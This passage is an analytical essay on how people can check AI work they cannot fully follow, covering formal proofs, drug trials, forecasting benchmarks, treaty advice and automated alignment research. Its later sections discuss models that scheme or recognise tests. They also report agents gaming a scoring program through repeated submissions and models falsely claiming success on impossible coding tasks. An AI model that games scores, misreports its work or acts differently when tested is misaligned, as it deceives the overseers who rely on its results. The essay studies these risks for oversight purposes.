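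Tymoczko illustrated the danger of accepting proofs on authority with a story about Martian mathematicians. One of them, Simon, is a genius who proves many theorems in the ordinary way. Later he starts to say that some proofs are too long to include but that he has verified them himself. The other Martians can reconstruct only some of these proofs, but they admire Simon so much that they accept all of his results because "Simon says". Tymoczko didn't consider this legitimate mathematics. He thought that appealing to a computer has the same form, but differs in that people have evidence that computers are reliable.

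Paul Teller (1980) replied that surveying is a way to check whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On this view, Appel and Haken had added to the ways mathematicians check proofs without changing the concept of proof. In the same year, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that traditional proofs also depend on experience, because a mathematician who does a long calculation by hand has to trust that people who calculate carefully usually get it right.

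Simon is very like a superhuman adviser, and these replies help to show that the Martians should ask him for a procedure that would catch him if he were wrong, even if they can't follow his proofs. A proof assistant provides one. The computer scientist Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq in 2005, so people no longer have to trust the original program. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich took a similar attitude to the Riemann proof. HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* reports him saying that he doesn't understand it yet, but that the computer is much pickier than he is and an argument that satisfies it will very probably satisfy him. People may also come to understand the proof later. *AI #196*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines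 to 76,000.

Scientists face a related problem with computer simulations, whose results have no formal proof. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) called a process epistemically opaque to someone who does not know everything about it that matters to whether its result is justified. He called it essentially opaque if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of this. No human can follow every step of a large climate simulation, so Humphreys concluded that science now depends on methods that go beyond human abilities, and that philosophers have to work out how people can assess them.

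Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss (2009) thought simulations raised few new philosophical problems, since scientists have long relied on instruments and calculations they couldn't fully inspect. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) accepted that simulations are opaque and argued that people can still justifiably trust them if the process is reliable. Evidence of reliability includes agreement with known solutions, agreement between different programs and the methods' past record.

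All of these count as checks, since a bad simulation would often fail them. They are weaker than checking a proof in Lean, partly because modellers adjust their simulations to fit the data they have. A climate model tuned to match twentieth-century temperatures gets less credit for matching them. The same applies to a simulation built by an AI that knows which results reviewers will compare it with. Holding back some of the data or waiting for new observations gives a better test.

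### Following a drug target to the clinic

The AI in the earlier example named a drug target for a degenerative disease and gave reasons that no team could fully assess. The company can test the target without assessing those reasons. Its scientists can first check whether people with a rare gene variant that weakens the target get the disease less often. They can then block the target in cells and animals. If the results look good, chemists develop a molecule that acts on the target, and doctors test the drug for safety in a few dozen people before trying it in larger groups of patients.

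Many wrong targets survive the early tests because a mouse with an artificial version of a disease is a poor stand-in for a patient. Verubecestat, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, blocks an enzyme involved in making amyloid, a protein that accumulates in patients' brains. Blocking the enzyme was a well-argued idea with considerable laboratory evidence behind it, and the drug lowered amyloid as intended. Only a large trial in patients showed that it didn't help them. Those who took it declined as fast as those who took a placebo (Egan and colleagues, 2018).

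A large placebo-controlled trial is a much stronger check. By the usual convention, a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial in a given trial, and companies often make trials big enough to detect a real benefit 90% of the time. If people gave the AI's target a 10% chance of being right, one successful trial would raise that to 80% and a second would raise it above 99%. As long as the AI doesn't run the trial or analyse the results, the 2.5% stays the same however convincing its argument was, because the trial measures whether the drug slows the disease.

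So the argument doesn't imply that people should refuse AI advice on curing diseases, which was the critic's main example. To test the suggestion, the company only needs to believe that the test is worth running. But distrust is still justified about whatever the trial leaves out. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them suffers a particular serious harm, the true rate could still be around 1 in 1,000. A trial that lasts 18 months also provides no direct evidence about the tenth year. Unlike an ordinary drug, one designed by an AI after long training to get drugs through trials might tend to do its damage where trials can't detect it, for the same reason that an AI trained on philosophers' grades keeps the errors that philosophers miss. Regulators could respond by following patients for longer and testing for harms that the AI had no opportunity to anticipate.

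### The disputed enzyme

Biologists are already testing AI suggestions, and one of them has led to a dispute. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a find in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial system now used to edit genes, as an odd series of repeats in DNA. Anthropic's researchers had asked Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, about 950 copies of the model searched for 21 hours, picked out some 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One copy found a long series of evenly spaced repeats next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase.

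People have confirmed part of this. Researchers can inspect the repeats in the sequence data without trusting Claude. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues also report, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that the repeats gave rise to distinct short RNAs in the laboratory when the virus infected its host. Goel (2026) explains in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that the enzyme was already known and that nobody has yet shown what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told reporters that the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing. The work has not been peer reviewed. So people have good reason to accept that the pattern exists, but very little reason so far to think it will be useful.

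The dispute is about who found it. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, claims his unpublished research describes essentially the same system, and that he shared drafts of it with Claude through a private account. He told CNN he could not show that Anthropic took his work. He thinks it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the company suggested. Anthropic has said it did not train the model on users' transcripts, and there is no established evidence that it used Mestre's work, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*.

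None of this counts against the pattern itself. If Mestre's group found the same repeats by its own methods, that is further evidence that they are real. But Claude deserves more credit as an adviser if it noticed the repeats unaided, which would show some ability to find things that biologists have missed, than if it had absorbed them from somebody's thesis. Yoon and colleagues cite the session transcripts as evidence that Claude recognised the pattern by examining the DNA directly. Outsiders can check the DNA more easily than Claude's training data, so they know more about whether this answer was right than about how far to trust Claude's next answer.

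### Science without a ready test

Scientists also make many judgments that no proof or experiment settles in time, such as how to interpret data, and a superhuman AI would presumably advise on these too. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of researchers the same records and asked whether football referees show more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, mostly because they analysed the records in different but defensible ways. An AI could run thousands of such analyses and write up the one its readers would like best, and each step in it would survive scrutiny.

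Readers can protect themselves by fixing the method before the AI sees the data, or by asking for the results of every reasonable analysis. Testing the answer on new data helps most, when such data is available. But if someone asks an AI why a civilisation collapsed 3,000 years ago, there may never be another collapse of the same kind to test the answer on. The argument for distrust then applies to the AI's interpretation, even if every fact it cites is correct.

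Theories can also precede the experiments that test them. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and detectors first registered them in 2015. Physicists may have to wait much longer to test some theories of quantum gravity, whose effects would show up directly only at energies around a million billion times those of the largest particle collider. If an AI proposed such a theory, people could check its mathematics in Lean and its agreement with existing measurements, but several incompatible theories might pass both tests. The argument therefore implies that physicists should not believe an untested theory just because an AI finds it compelling. This seems right, and they lose little by it, because they can keep working on the theory without believing it. Physicists have more reason to believe a theory that has passed many severe tests, and such a theory can support conclusions about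 things that nobody will observe.

Distrust matters more when people ask an AI what to investigate, since they have to commit money and careers to the answer. Even in mathematics, Lean can't help them judge that answer, because a formal proof doesn't show that a theorem is new or important. According to Infobae, several mathematicians suggested to *Scientific American* that OpenAI's model had itself chosen some of the questions answered in the company's manuscripts, because they were so specific that the mathematicians doubted anyone at the company had thought of them.

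Claude's search for enzymes involved the same kind of choice on a small scale. Biologists can study the 20 candidates it recommended, but the other 3,480 might include something better. They could also examine 60 of the rejected candidates, chosen at random. If none of the 60 was interesting, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the rejected candidates were, though that could still mean up to about 170 missed discoveries. This check is weak, but biologists can do it because each candidate takes only days or weeks to examine.

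A government that asks an AI which approach to dementia to fund for twenty years can't test the alternatives so easily. If the programme succeeds, nobody learns whether another would have succeeded sooner, and if it fails, the AI can probably explain convincingly why it was still the best choice. The government could split the money between several approaches and compare them after five years. That would give it some evidence about the AI's judgment, but it would have to fund approaches that the AI had advised against.

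## Judging strategic advice

Strategic questions have true answers. A treaty either will or won't keep a dangerous technology under control for forty years, and a different treaty either would or wouldn't have done better. A superhuman AI could therefore be right about strategy in the same sense that it could be right about a drug target. But the rival governments in the earlier example can't run a trial of their treaty before signing it, and they will get most of the evidence about the AI's advice after they have acted on it.

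### Why the treaty is hard to check

The most obvious obstacle to judging the AI's advice is the wait for results. The treaty's faults may not show until the thirtieth year, and by then the officials who took the advice will have retired and nobody will be using the model that gave it. Drug trials are slow too, but a company can keep a drug off the market until the trial ends. The governments have to decide about the treaty now, because putting it off is also a decision.

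They could shorten the delay by asking the AI to predict what will happen in the first two years if it is right, such as how many inspections each country will allow. An early failure would be a useful warning, but an early success would be weaker evidence, because a treaty that will collapse in its thirtieth year may look just like a sound one in its second. If training rewarded the AI for plans that looked good after two years, it might have become especially good at drafting treaties that look sound early and collapse later.

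The governments will also see only one outcome. Suppose a well-designed treaty has an 80% chance of lasting forty years, and a badly designed one has a 40% chance. If the governments start with even odds that theirs is well designed and it lasts, the probability that it was well designed rises only to 67%. If it collapses, there is still a 25% chance that the AI gave them good advice. Medical researchers avoid this problem by testing a treatment on thousands of patients, but the governments can't repeat the treaty.

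In practice they couldn't even estimate those two rates, because so many other things affect whether a treaty lasts. The technology might stay under control because it proved harder to build than expected, or because a rival ran out of money. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and today nine countries have them. Even with more than fifty years of evidence, scholars still disagree about how much of the difference is due to the treaty and how much to American security guarantees or other causes.

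### How well AI systems forecast

Strategic advice depends on forecasts, and people can test forecasts about the near future. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. The forecaster gives a probability p, the outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is the average of (p − o)² across questions. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

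Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 95% scores about 0.27, where lower is better. A persuasive argument for 95% doesn't change the score, so an AI can't pass this check by being convincing.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. It uses Brier scores adjusted for difficulty. Half of the overall score comes from questions about data series such as share prices, and half from questions on forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events. In spring 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters scored about 0.039 on the market questions and the best AI about 0.059.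 Those scores are equivalent to always giving the right answer a probability of about 80% and 76%, respectively.

The gap soon closed. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, and that one, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions. The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment, which the institute admits is becoming less reliable. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but both points seem fair.

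Scores on the market questions may also reflect the market's skill rather than the entrants' own, because entrants can see the market's price, which is itself a good forecast. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had scored worse than the price, and that none had reliably beaten it. The source of the AI's forecast may not matter to someone who wants a cheap one, but there is no market in whether a treaty will last forty years, so the governments would need the AI's own judgment.

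A tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus allows a more direct comparison, since humans and AI systems answered the same questions in the same months. In early 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of these, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus combined the best bots into one team and the professionals into another. The bot team averaged −1.25 points per question against the humans, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could be better. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had averaged −20.03. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot in the 2026 tournament.

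On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions covered about four months and included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one man in Texas built the winner in less than 150 hours, and that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such successes to exhibition results. Even so, people now have good reason to give the best AI forecasts about the next few months roughly as much weight as those of top human forecasters.

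### Why the record thins out

The governments need forecasts over decades, and there is hardly any track record for those. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but only a fraction of its questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons, according to Good Judgment. Human forecasters have the same difficulty. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about long-term risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's report on their accuracy, covers 38 near-term questions that resolved by mid-2025. The tournament was mainly about longer-term forecasts, which can't be scored until much later.

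People can learn little about an adviser's accuracy from a few resolved questions. An adviser that is right 90% of the time has a 74% chance of getting at least nine out of ten forecasts right. An adviser that is right 80% of the time, and so makes twice as many mistakes, has a 38% chance. If people think a new adviser is equally likely to be either kind, and it gets at least nine out of ten right, the probability that it is the better kind rises only from 50% to 66%.

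With 100 forecasts, the better adviser has a 93% chance of getting at least 86 right and the worse one has an 8% chance, so people could tell them apart fairly well. Collecting 100 forecasts is easy if each can be scored within a week. Someone could ask an AI 100 ten-year questions today and score them all in 2036, but by then people would presumably be asking a different model for advice, and the scores would apply only to the old one.

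The calculation also assumes that the forecasts succeed or fail independently. A war or a financial crisis could make dozens of ten-year forecasts wrong at once, so 100 of them might be worth only ten independent ones, or fewer. Something like this has already happened with forecasts of AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post, reports that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that an AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics, such as the Riemann hypothesis, before the end of the year. Some experts treat these misses as a single large error, because AI capabilities tend to advance together. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from how often similar things happened in the past works badly for AI. A treaty on a dangerous new technology might depend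 on forecasts of this sort.

The governments could instead assume that an AI's skill over months carries over to decades, but *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. In its simulated forecasting test of 28 models, the more capable models tended to do better at the shortest horizon and worse at the longest.

### When experience makes an expert

If people can't score an adviser's long-term forecasts, they might still ask whether the adviser could have learned to make good ones. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein addressed this question for human experts in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgment is often flawed, and Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuitions are remarkably good, but they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. They concluded that people develop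 skilled intuition only if their environment contains reliable cues to what will happen and they have had enough practice with good feedback to learn those cues.

An experienced fire commander meets both conditions. Buildings usually give some sign before they collapse, and the commander has seen many fires and found out how each one ended. Long-term political forecasters meet neither condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for many years and found that the experts predicted distant political events no more accurately than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that such forecasting is impossible because history is too complex. For example, the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female, but nobody can say how.

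Tetlock's result shows that the experts' experience didn't help them, but not why. There may have been no cues, or the experts may have failed to find them. A superhuman AI might find cues that humans have missed. It can also do long explicit calculations, whereas Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition. But it would still need enough cases to learn from. Even after reading everything that historians have written about arms control, it would have only a few dozen treaties to study, and hardly any of them cover a technology like this one.

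In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe a physician in the early twentieth century who often felt that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He examined these patients by touching their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and they did develop typhoid. Acting on strategic advice can also cause the outcome that the advice predicted. If an AI predicts that a rival will break a treaty and advises a government to rearm, the rival may respond by breaking the treaty. The forecast would then count as correct, and the government would probably trust the AI more.

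The governments could also have human strategists review the AI's draft, but those strategists learned their trade in the same environment where Tetlock's experts forecast poorly. Their confidence in the draft wouldn't be much evidence that it was good, because, as Kahneman and Klein point out, people's confidence often depends on how well the information fits together and not on its quality. A superhuman AI could presumably make a coherent case even for a bad treaty. So there is little reason to expect this review to catch a bad treaty, although the reviewers might catch a bad clause whose effects would appear within a year.

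### From forecasting to advising

Even a perfect record of forecasts wouldn't show that an AI gives good advice, because an adviser has to say what would happen under each option, and people only observe the outcome of the option they choose. Suppose there are 200 pairs of rival governments, half on fairly good terms and half hostile. Eighty of the friendlier pairs and 20 of the hostile ones sign a treaty. Over the next twenty years, 5% of the friendlier pairs and 40% of the hostile pairs go to war, and the treaty doesn't change either rate.

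Of the 100 pairs that signed, 12 go to war, compared with 33 of the 100 that didn't. An AI that forecast a 12% chance of war for every pair that signed and 33% for every other pair would be well calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as it predicts. A government that read these forecasts as advice would think that signing cuts the risk of war by almost two thirds, although signing has no effect on the risk.

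An AI could do better by forecasting the friendlier and the hostile pairs separately, which would reveal that the treaty has no effect. Astral Codex Ten explains that AI forecasters could in principle work through far more such combinations than anyone could ask of human forecasters. At least one company is already trying something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method works only if the AI includes every factor that influences both who signs and who goes to war. Readers can't easily confirm that no factor is missing, for the same reason that programmers can't easily confirm that no bugs remain.

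AI systems may also be worse at the simpler task of estimating how likely one event is if another happens. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year before the post and found that AIs did significantly worse on these conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Newer systems have probably improved, but the experts the blogger consulted thought these systems were still behind the top human forecasters.

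The institute is now using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on, as many times as they like. This lets them observe what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can do with a real treaty. If an AI gave poor causal advice in the game, people would have a good reason not to trust it with foreign policy. Good advice in the game would be weaker evidence for trusting it, because the game, unlike governments, has fixed rules that the AI can learn.

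Strategists also have to decide which questions to ask, and Good Judgment notes that no current benchmark measures this skill. An AI that accurately answers every question about compliance with a treaty won't help much if the real danger is a country that nobody thought to include in it.

### Wei Dai on long-term strategy

Wei Dai has warned for several years that AI may improve more slowly at philosophy and long-term strategy than at mathematics, coding and science. One reason he gives is that developers train AI systems with either huge amounts of data or fast, cheap feedback, and these two fields offer neither. A model can attempt thousands of coding problems in an hour and learn from the results, but it can't do the same with forty-year treaties. Dai also thinks AI could slow progress in both fields if its ability to convince people of plausible ideas improves faster than its ability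 to find true ones.

Dai, one of the leading proponents of distrust of AI answers in philosophy, already extends much of that distrust to strategy, so pointing out that his reasoning also covers treaties wouldn't undermine his position. His claim differs slightly from the argument in the first section, because it is about how good the AI will be, while that argument is about whether people can tell. But a shortage of timely outcomes supports both, since an outcome that arrives too late to train the AI usually also arrives too late to check it. Dai still considers humans terrible at strategy and thinks that good strategic advice from AI would help a great deal if people found some way to trust or verify it.

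The best argument against Dai is that developers can manufacture the feedback. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training language models to forecast world events by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and doesn't need examples of good reasoning for the model to copy. The news provides an enormous supply of questions with known outcomes. Hindustan Times adds that companies can wipe a bot's memory and run it on the same past questions as often as they like, which no human forecaster can do. The bots' improvement from −20.03 to −1.25 in about a year suggests that judgment about world events doesn't have to lag far behind other skills. Dai himself has also suggested, against his own view, that science may have to wait for experiments, whereas an AI could do strategic thinking as fast as it can run.

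Dai can reply that his claim was about long horizons, and that he was already worried about fast thinking without feedback. His opponents then need feedback on long-term forecasts, which history might provide. Developers could train a model only on text written before 1930, ask it about the following forty years and score the answers immediately. Astral Codex Ten calls removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI the dream version of this experiment.

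It would be hard to do well. Developers can't simply tell a current model to ignore information from its training. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research and other work, cites a 52% gap in Brier scores between models without information about the outcomes and models that had it but were told to pretend they didn't. Developers would have to train a new model on the much smaller amount of text that survives from before 1930, and its results might not apply to a superhuman model trained on everything since. They would also be scoring it on a single history, and one man's death in 1930 could have changed most of the answers. They could add starting dates, such as 1850 and 1890, but the periods would overlap and even less text survives from before those dates.

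These experiments might show that an AI is bad at long-term strategy, and a good result would justify a little more trust. Until somebody runs them, the governments could avoid relying on a forty-year forecast by asking the AI for a treaty that they renegotiate every five years. Each decision would then depend mainly on forecasts short enough for people to have a record of the AI's accuracy. The AI might object that a five-year promise is too weak to stop anyone from cheating. That could well be true, but the governments would have no good way to check a claim about what would happen under a treaty that nobody has signed.

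## Judging AI-produced alignment research

The rival governments could at least ask for a treaty that they revise every five years. An AI developer that releases a much more capable model may not be able to revise that decision, because a model with its own goals might prevent it from doing so. Alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend, is supposed to prevent this. Many plans for advanced AI depend on AI systems doing most of that research. If people shouldn't rely on AI research that they can't check, those plans have a serious problem, and a critic can fairly ask what the alternative is.

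### The plan to automate the research

In 2022, Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, suggested aiming for a "minimal viable product" for alignment. In the software industry, the term means the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. People would build an AI that they could trust to help with alignment research, then work out with its help how to align a superintelligence. Carlsmith adopts the idea and sets the minimum at an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

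Carlsmith's main reason for using AI to do alignment research is speed. Human researchers are few and slow, and if AI systems start to do most of the work of building more capable AI, alignment research that depends on humans will fall behind. He also argues that this research AI can't be harder to build than a safe superintelligence, since a safe superintelligence could do the same research. So anyone who thinks humans could solve the whole alignment problem unaided should also think they could build the research AI. At first, the people judging its work would only have to recognise research as good as the best humans produce, which they already do with their colleagues, rather than research far beyond their own abilities.

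Carlsmith would automate experimental work first. In one experiment he cites, researchers trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways. Other researchers can repeat an experiment like this quickly because it runs on computers. Other alignment research is conceptual, such as working out how a future system might go wrong or which overall strategy to follow. Carlsmith is much less confident about automating this part, but he thinks that a huge amount of experimental research would help people learn to judge conceptual work. For example, researchers could write subtly flawed philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance enable people who missed the flaws to notice them. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can use the AI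 to reproduce them.

This may look as circular as Shah's proposal that an obedient AI could help people learn to recognise good philosophy. Carlsmith replies that people might not need much new conceptual research to build an AI that can do such research, just as they might not need much new physics to build an AI physicist. The reply is somewhat persuasive, because the experiments' results wouldn't depend on whether anyone found the AI's philosophy convincing. But he grants that showing the research AI to be safe is partly a conceptual task, since somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk. He is cautiously optimistic that humans can do this without much AI help.

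### How the plan could produce a false all-clear

Bowkis and colleagues expect problems at this step of the plan. In the plan they describe, humans and many copies of the current model study the next model and estimate the probability that it is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a goal its developers did not intend. If the probability is low enough, the developer deploys the next model, which then helps to study its successor.

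Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the current model isn't scheming, the research could look compelling, contain serious errors and convince everyone that a dangerous model is safe. They set aside two other ways the chain could break. The current model could be scheming and sabotage the research, or nobody could find a way to align the next model, in which case the researchers would at least know that they had failed.

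Alignment is harder to measure than coding ability. Developers can count how many programming problems a model solves, but they can't safely find out whether it would do serious harm by giving it the chance. Researchers therefore measure proxies, such as whether the model answers honestly in tests, what its internal activity looks like, or how a weaker model behaves after being deliberately trained to misbehave. They then have to judge how much the results show about the model they care about, and that judgment can be badly wrong even when the experiment is entirely correct about the proxy.

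Suppose a model tells no lies in 10,000 honesty tests. If the tests were a random sample of real use, people could be fairly confident that it lies less than once in 3,000 conversations. But if the model can tell when someone is testing it, people can learn very little from those results about how it behaves the rest of the time. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help anyone find out which is the case.

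### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues' second concern is how people combine the evidence. They imagine that the current model has written ten research papers, each with some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the evidence adds up quickly. But all ten might rely on the theory that an AI assistant behaves like one of the human-like characters it learned from its training text. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

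Bowkis and colleagues don't put numbers on this, so the ones here are only an illustration. Suppose the next model is as likely to be scheming as not. Suppose also that a paper would always get a favourable result if the model isn't scheming, and would get one half the time if it is. Each favourable paper then halves the odds of scheming. After ten independent favourable papers, the odds are 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%.

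Now suppose that all ten papers rest on one assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false, and that if it is false, all ten results will be favourable whether or not the model is scheming. A scheming model then gets ten favourable results with probability 0.8 × (1/1,024) + 0.2, or just over 20%. A model that isn't scheming still gets them every time. The odds of scheming are therefore about 0.2 to 1, or a probability of 17%.

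| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if all rest on the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 100 | almost zero | 17% |

A developer that missed the shared assumption would think the risk about 170 times smaller than it is, even if every paper were correct about what it measured. Having an AI write 90 more papers that rest on the same assumption would make no noticeable difference. But one paper that doesn't rest on it, and also halves the odds, would lower the chance of scheming from 17% to 9%. Testing the assumption itself would be better still. If researchers reduced the chance that it is false from 20% to 2%, the same ten papers would bring the chance of scheming down to about 2%.

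To do either, though, people have to know what the assumption is. Some shared assumptions are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique to inspect a model's internals, but Bowkis and colleagues expect others to go unnoticed. Copies of one AI have the same training and probably make many of the same mistakes, and the humans reviewing their work share biases too. The dependence can also change suddenly. If the next model learned to influence its own training, the arguments in every paper that relied on it being unable to do so would fail at the same time.

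The developer could ask the AI to pick the few most important papers, which would make the evidence easier to combine. But the developer would then be trusting the AI's judgment about which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues think that methods from forecasting and safety engineering may help, including diagrams that map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. These diagrams can only include connections that somebody has thought of.

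### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in AI research will probably be harder to find than errors in human research, even though human researchers also rely on proxies and miss shared assumptions. One reason is optimisation pressure, as with the essays that philosophers graded. Another is that AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an AI might write a test for scheming and save it in a file called scheming_test.py, where the model taking the test could see the name. A reviewer who noticed this could fix it in seconds. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so they might recognise a test from clues that no reviewer would check.

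AI systems will also produce far more research than people can read carefully, and reviewers may feel pressure to hurry. Later, AI systems may choose the measures of success as well as try to score well on them, and a flaw in one measure would then affect all the research that relied on it. Some arguments may eventually use concepts that no human can follow, and reviewers then couldn't find an error however long they spent.

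The evidence for this is mixed. Bowkis and colleagues cite the convincing but false proofs that Feldman and Karbasi found, and cheating and false claims of success on impossible coding tasks. They take the rates of cheating and false claims from system cards, the reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish on their tests of new models. These rates show that AI systems sometimes pass off failure as success when they can't succeed, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary research. The developers also knew that the tasks were impossible, so they could easily recognise a false claim. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. Their claim that later errors won't be is a prediction, though a reasonable one given optimisation pressure.

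### Learning from mistakes

Scientists usually find the errors that reviewers miss, as physicists eventually did with the aether, when later experiments go wrong or a machine doesn't work. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on this. If researchers underestimate the risk, the developer may deploy a misaligned model before anyone discovers the mistake, which could be catastrophic.

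This seems true of the worst errors but not of most. If a released model turns out to flatter its users, the developer can retrain it, and researchers learn something about why their tests missed the problem. Carlsmith also points out that people can use evidence to predict behaviour in untested situations. Before handing Bob a butcher's knife, for example, he can be quite confident that Bob won't stab him with it. But part of his confidence comes from knowing how people like Bob behave around knives, and nobody has seen how any AI behaves when it could take control from humans and get away with it. Carlsmith thinks a superintelligence might not be able to do that as soon as it is built, so researchers might be able to study it in confinement first. They would then have to consider whether it was behaving well because it was confined.

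### Research that an AI can score

Anthropic has tested how well current models do alignment research when success has a clear measure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (including Leike, who now works at Anthropic) had nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. This is a small-scale version of humans supervising an AI smarter than they are. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

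The agents also found ways to cheat, none of which the researchers had expected. They could submit predictions to a scoring program as often as they liked, so for each of the five examples they were least sure about, they changed the prediction and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the right answer. Sometimes they trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to do best. On a version of the problem about judging computer programs, they ran the programs to see which ones worked.

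A score that an agent can check hundreds of times is weak evidence that its method is good, so Wen and colleagues tested two of the methods on new kinds of data. The best one worked on both mathematics and coding, but the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance, although they suspect that they hadn't adapted the method well. The agents had found something real, but it held up much less well in these tests than the score of 0.97 would suggest.

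A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered a wider range of problems. Its ten kinds of misbehaviour included deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train a small model out of it. The agents could see their scores on three to five standard tests, but the researchers kept another test hidden from them. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

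On the hidden test, the agents' top method improved on the untrained model for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The trained models did better in almost every case on Petri, an audit that uses longer conversations designed by another AI to provoke bad behaviour. These are much better checks than the scores the agents were trying to raise, because the agents had no chance to learn what would pass.

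Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea of their own. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the humans tried, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' best method was picked from about 150. Even if all 150 had been equally good, the luckiest would have looked clearly better than the rest. Chen and colleagues say the comparison isn't direct.

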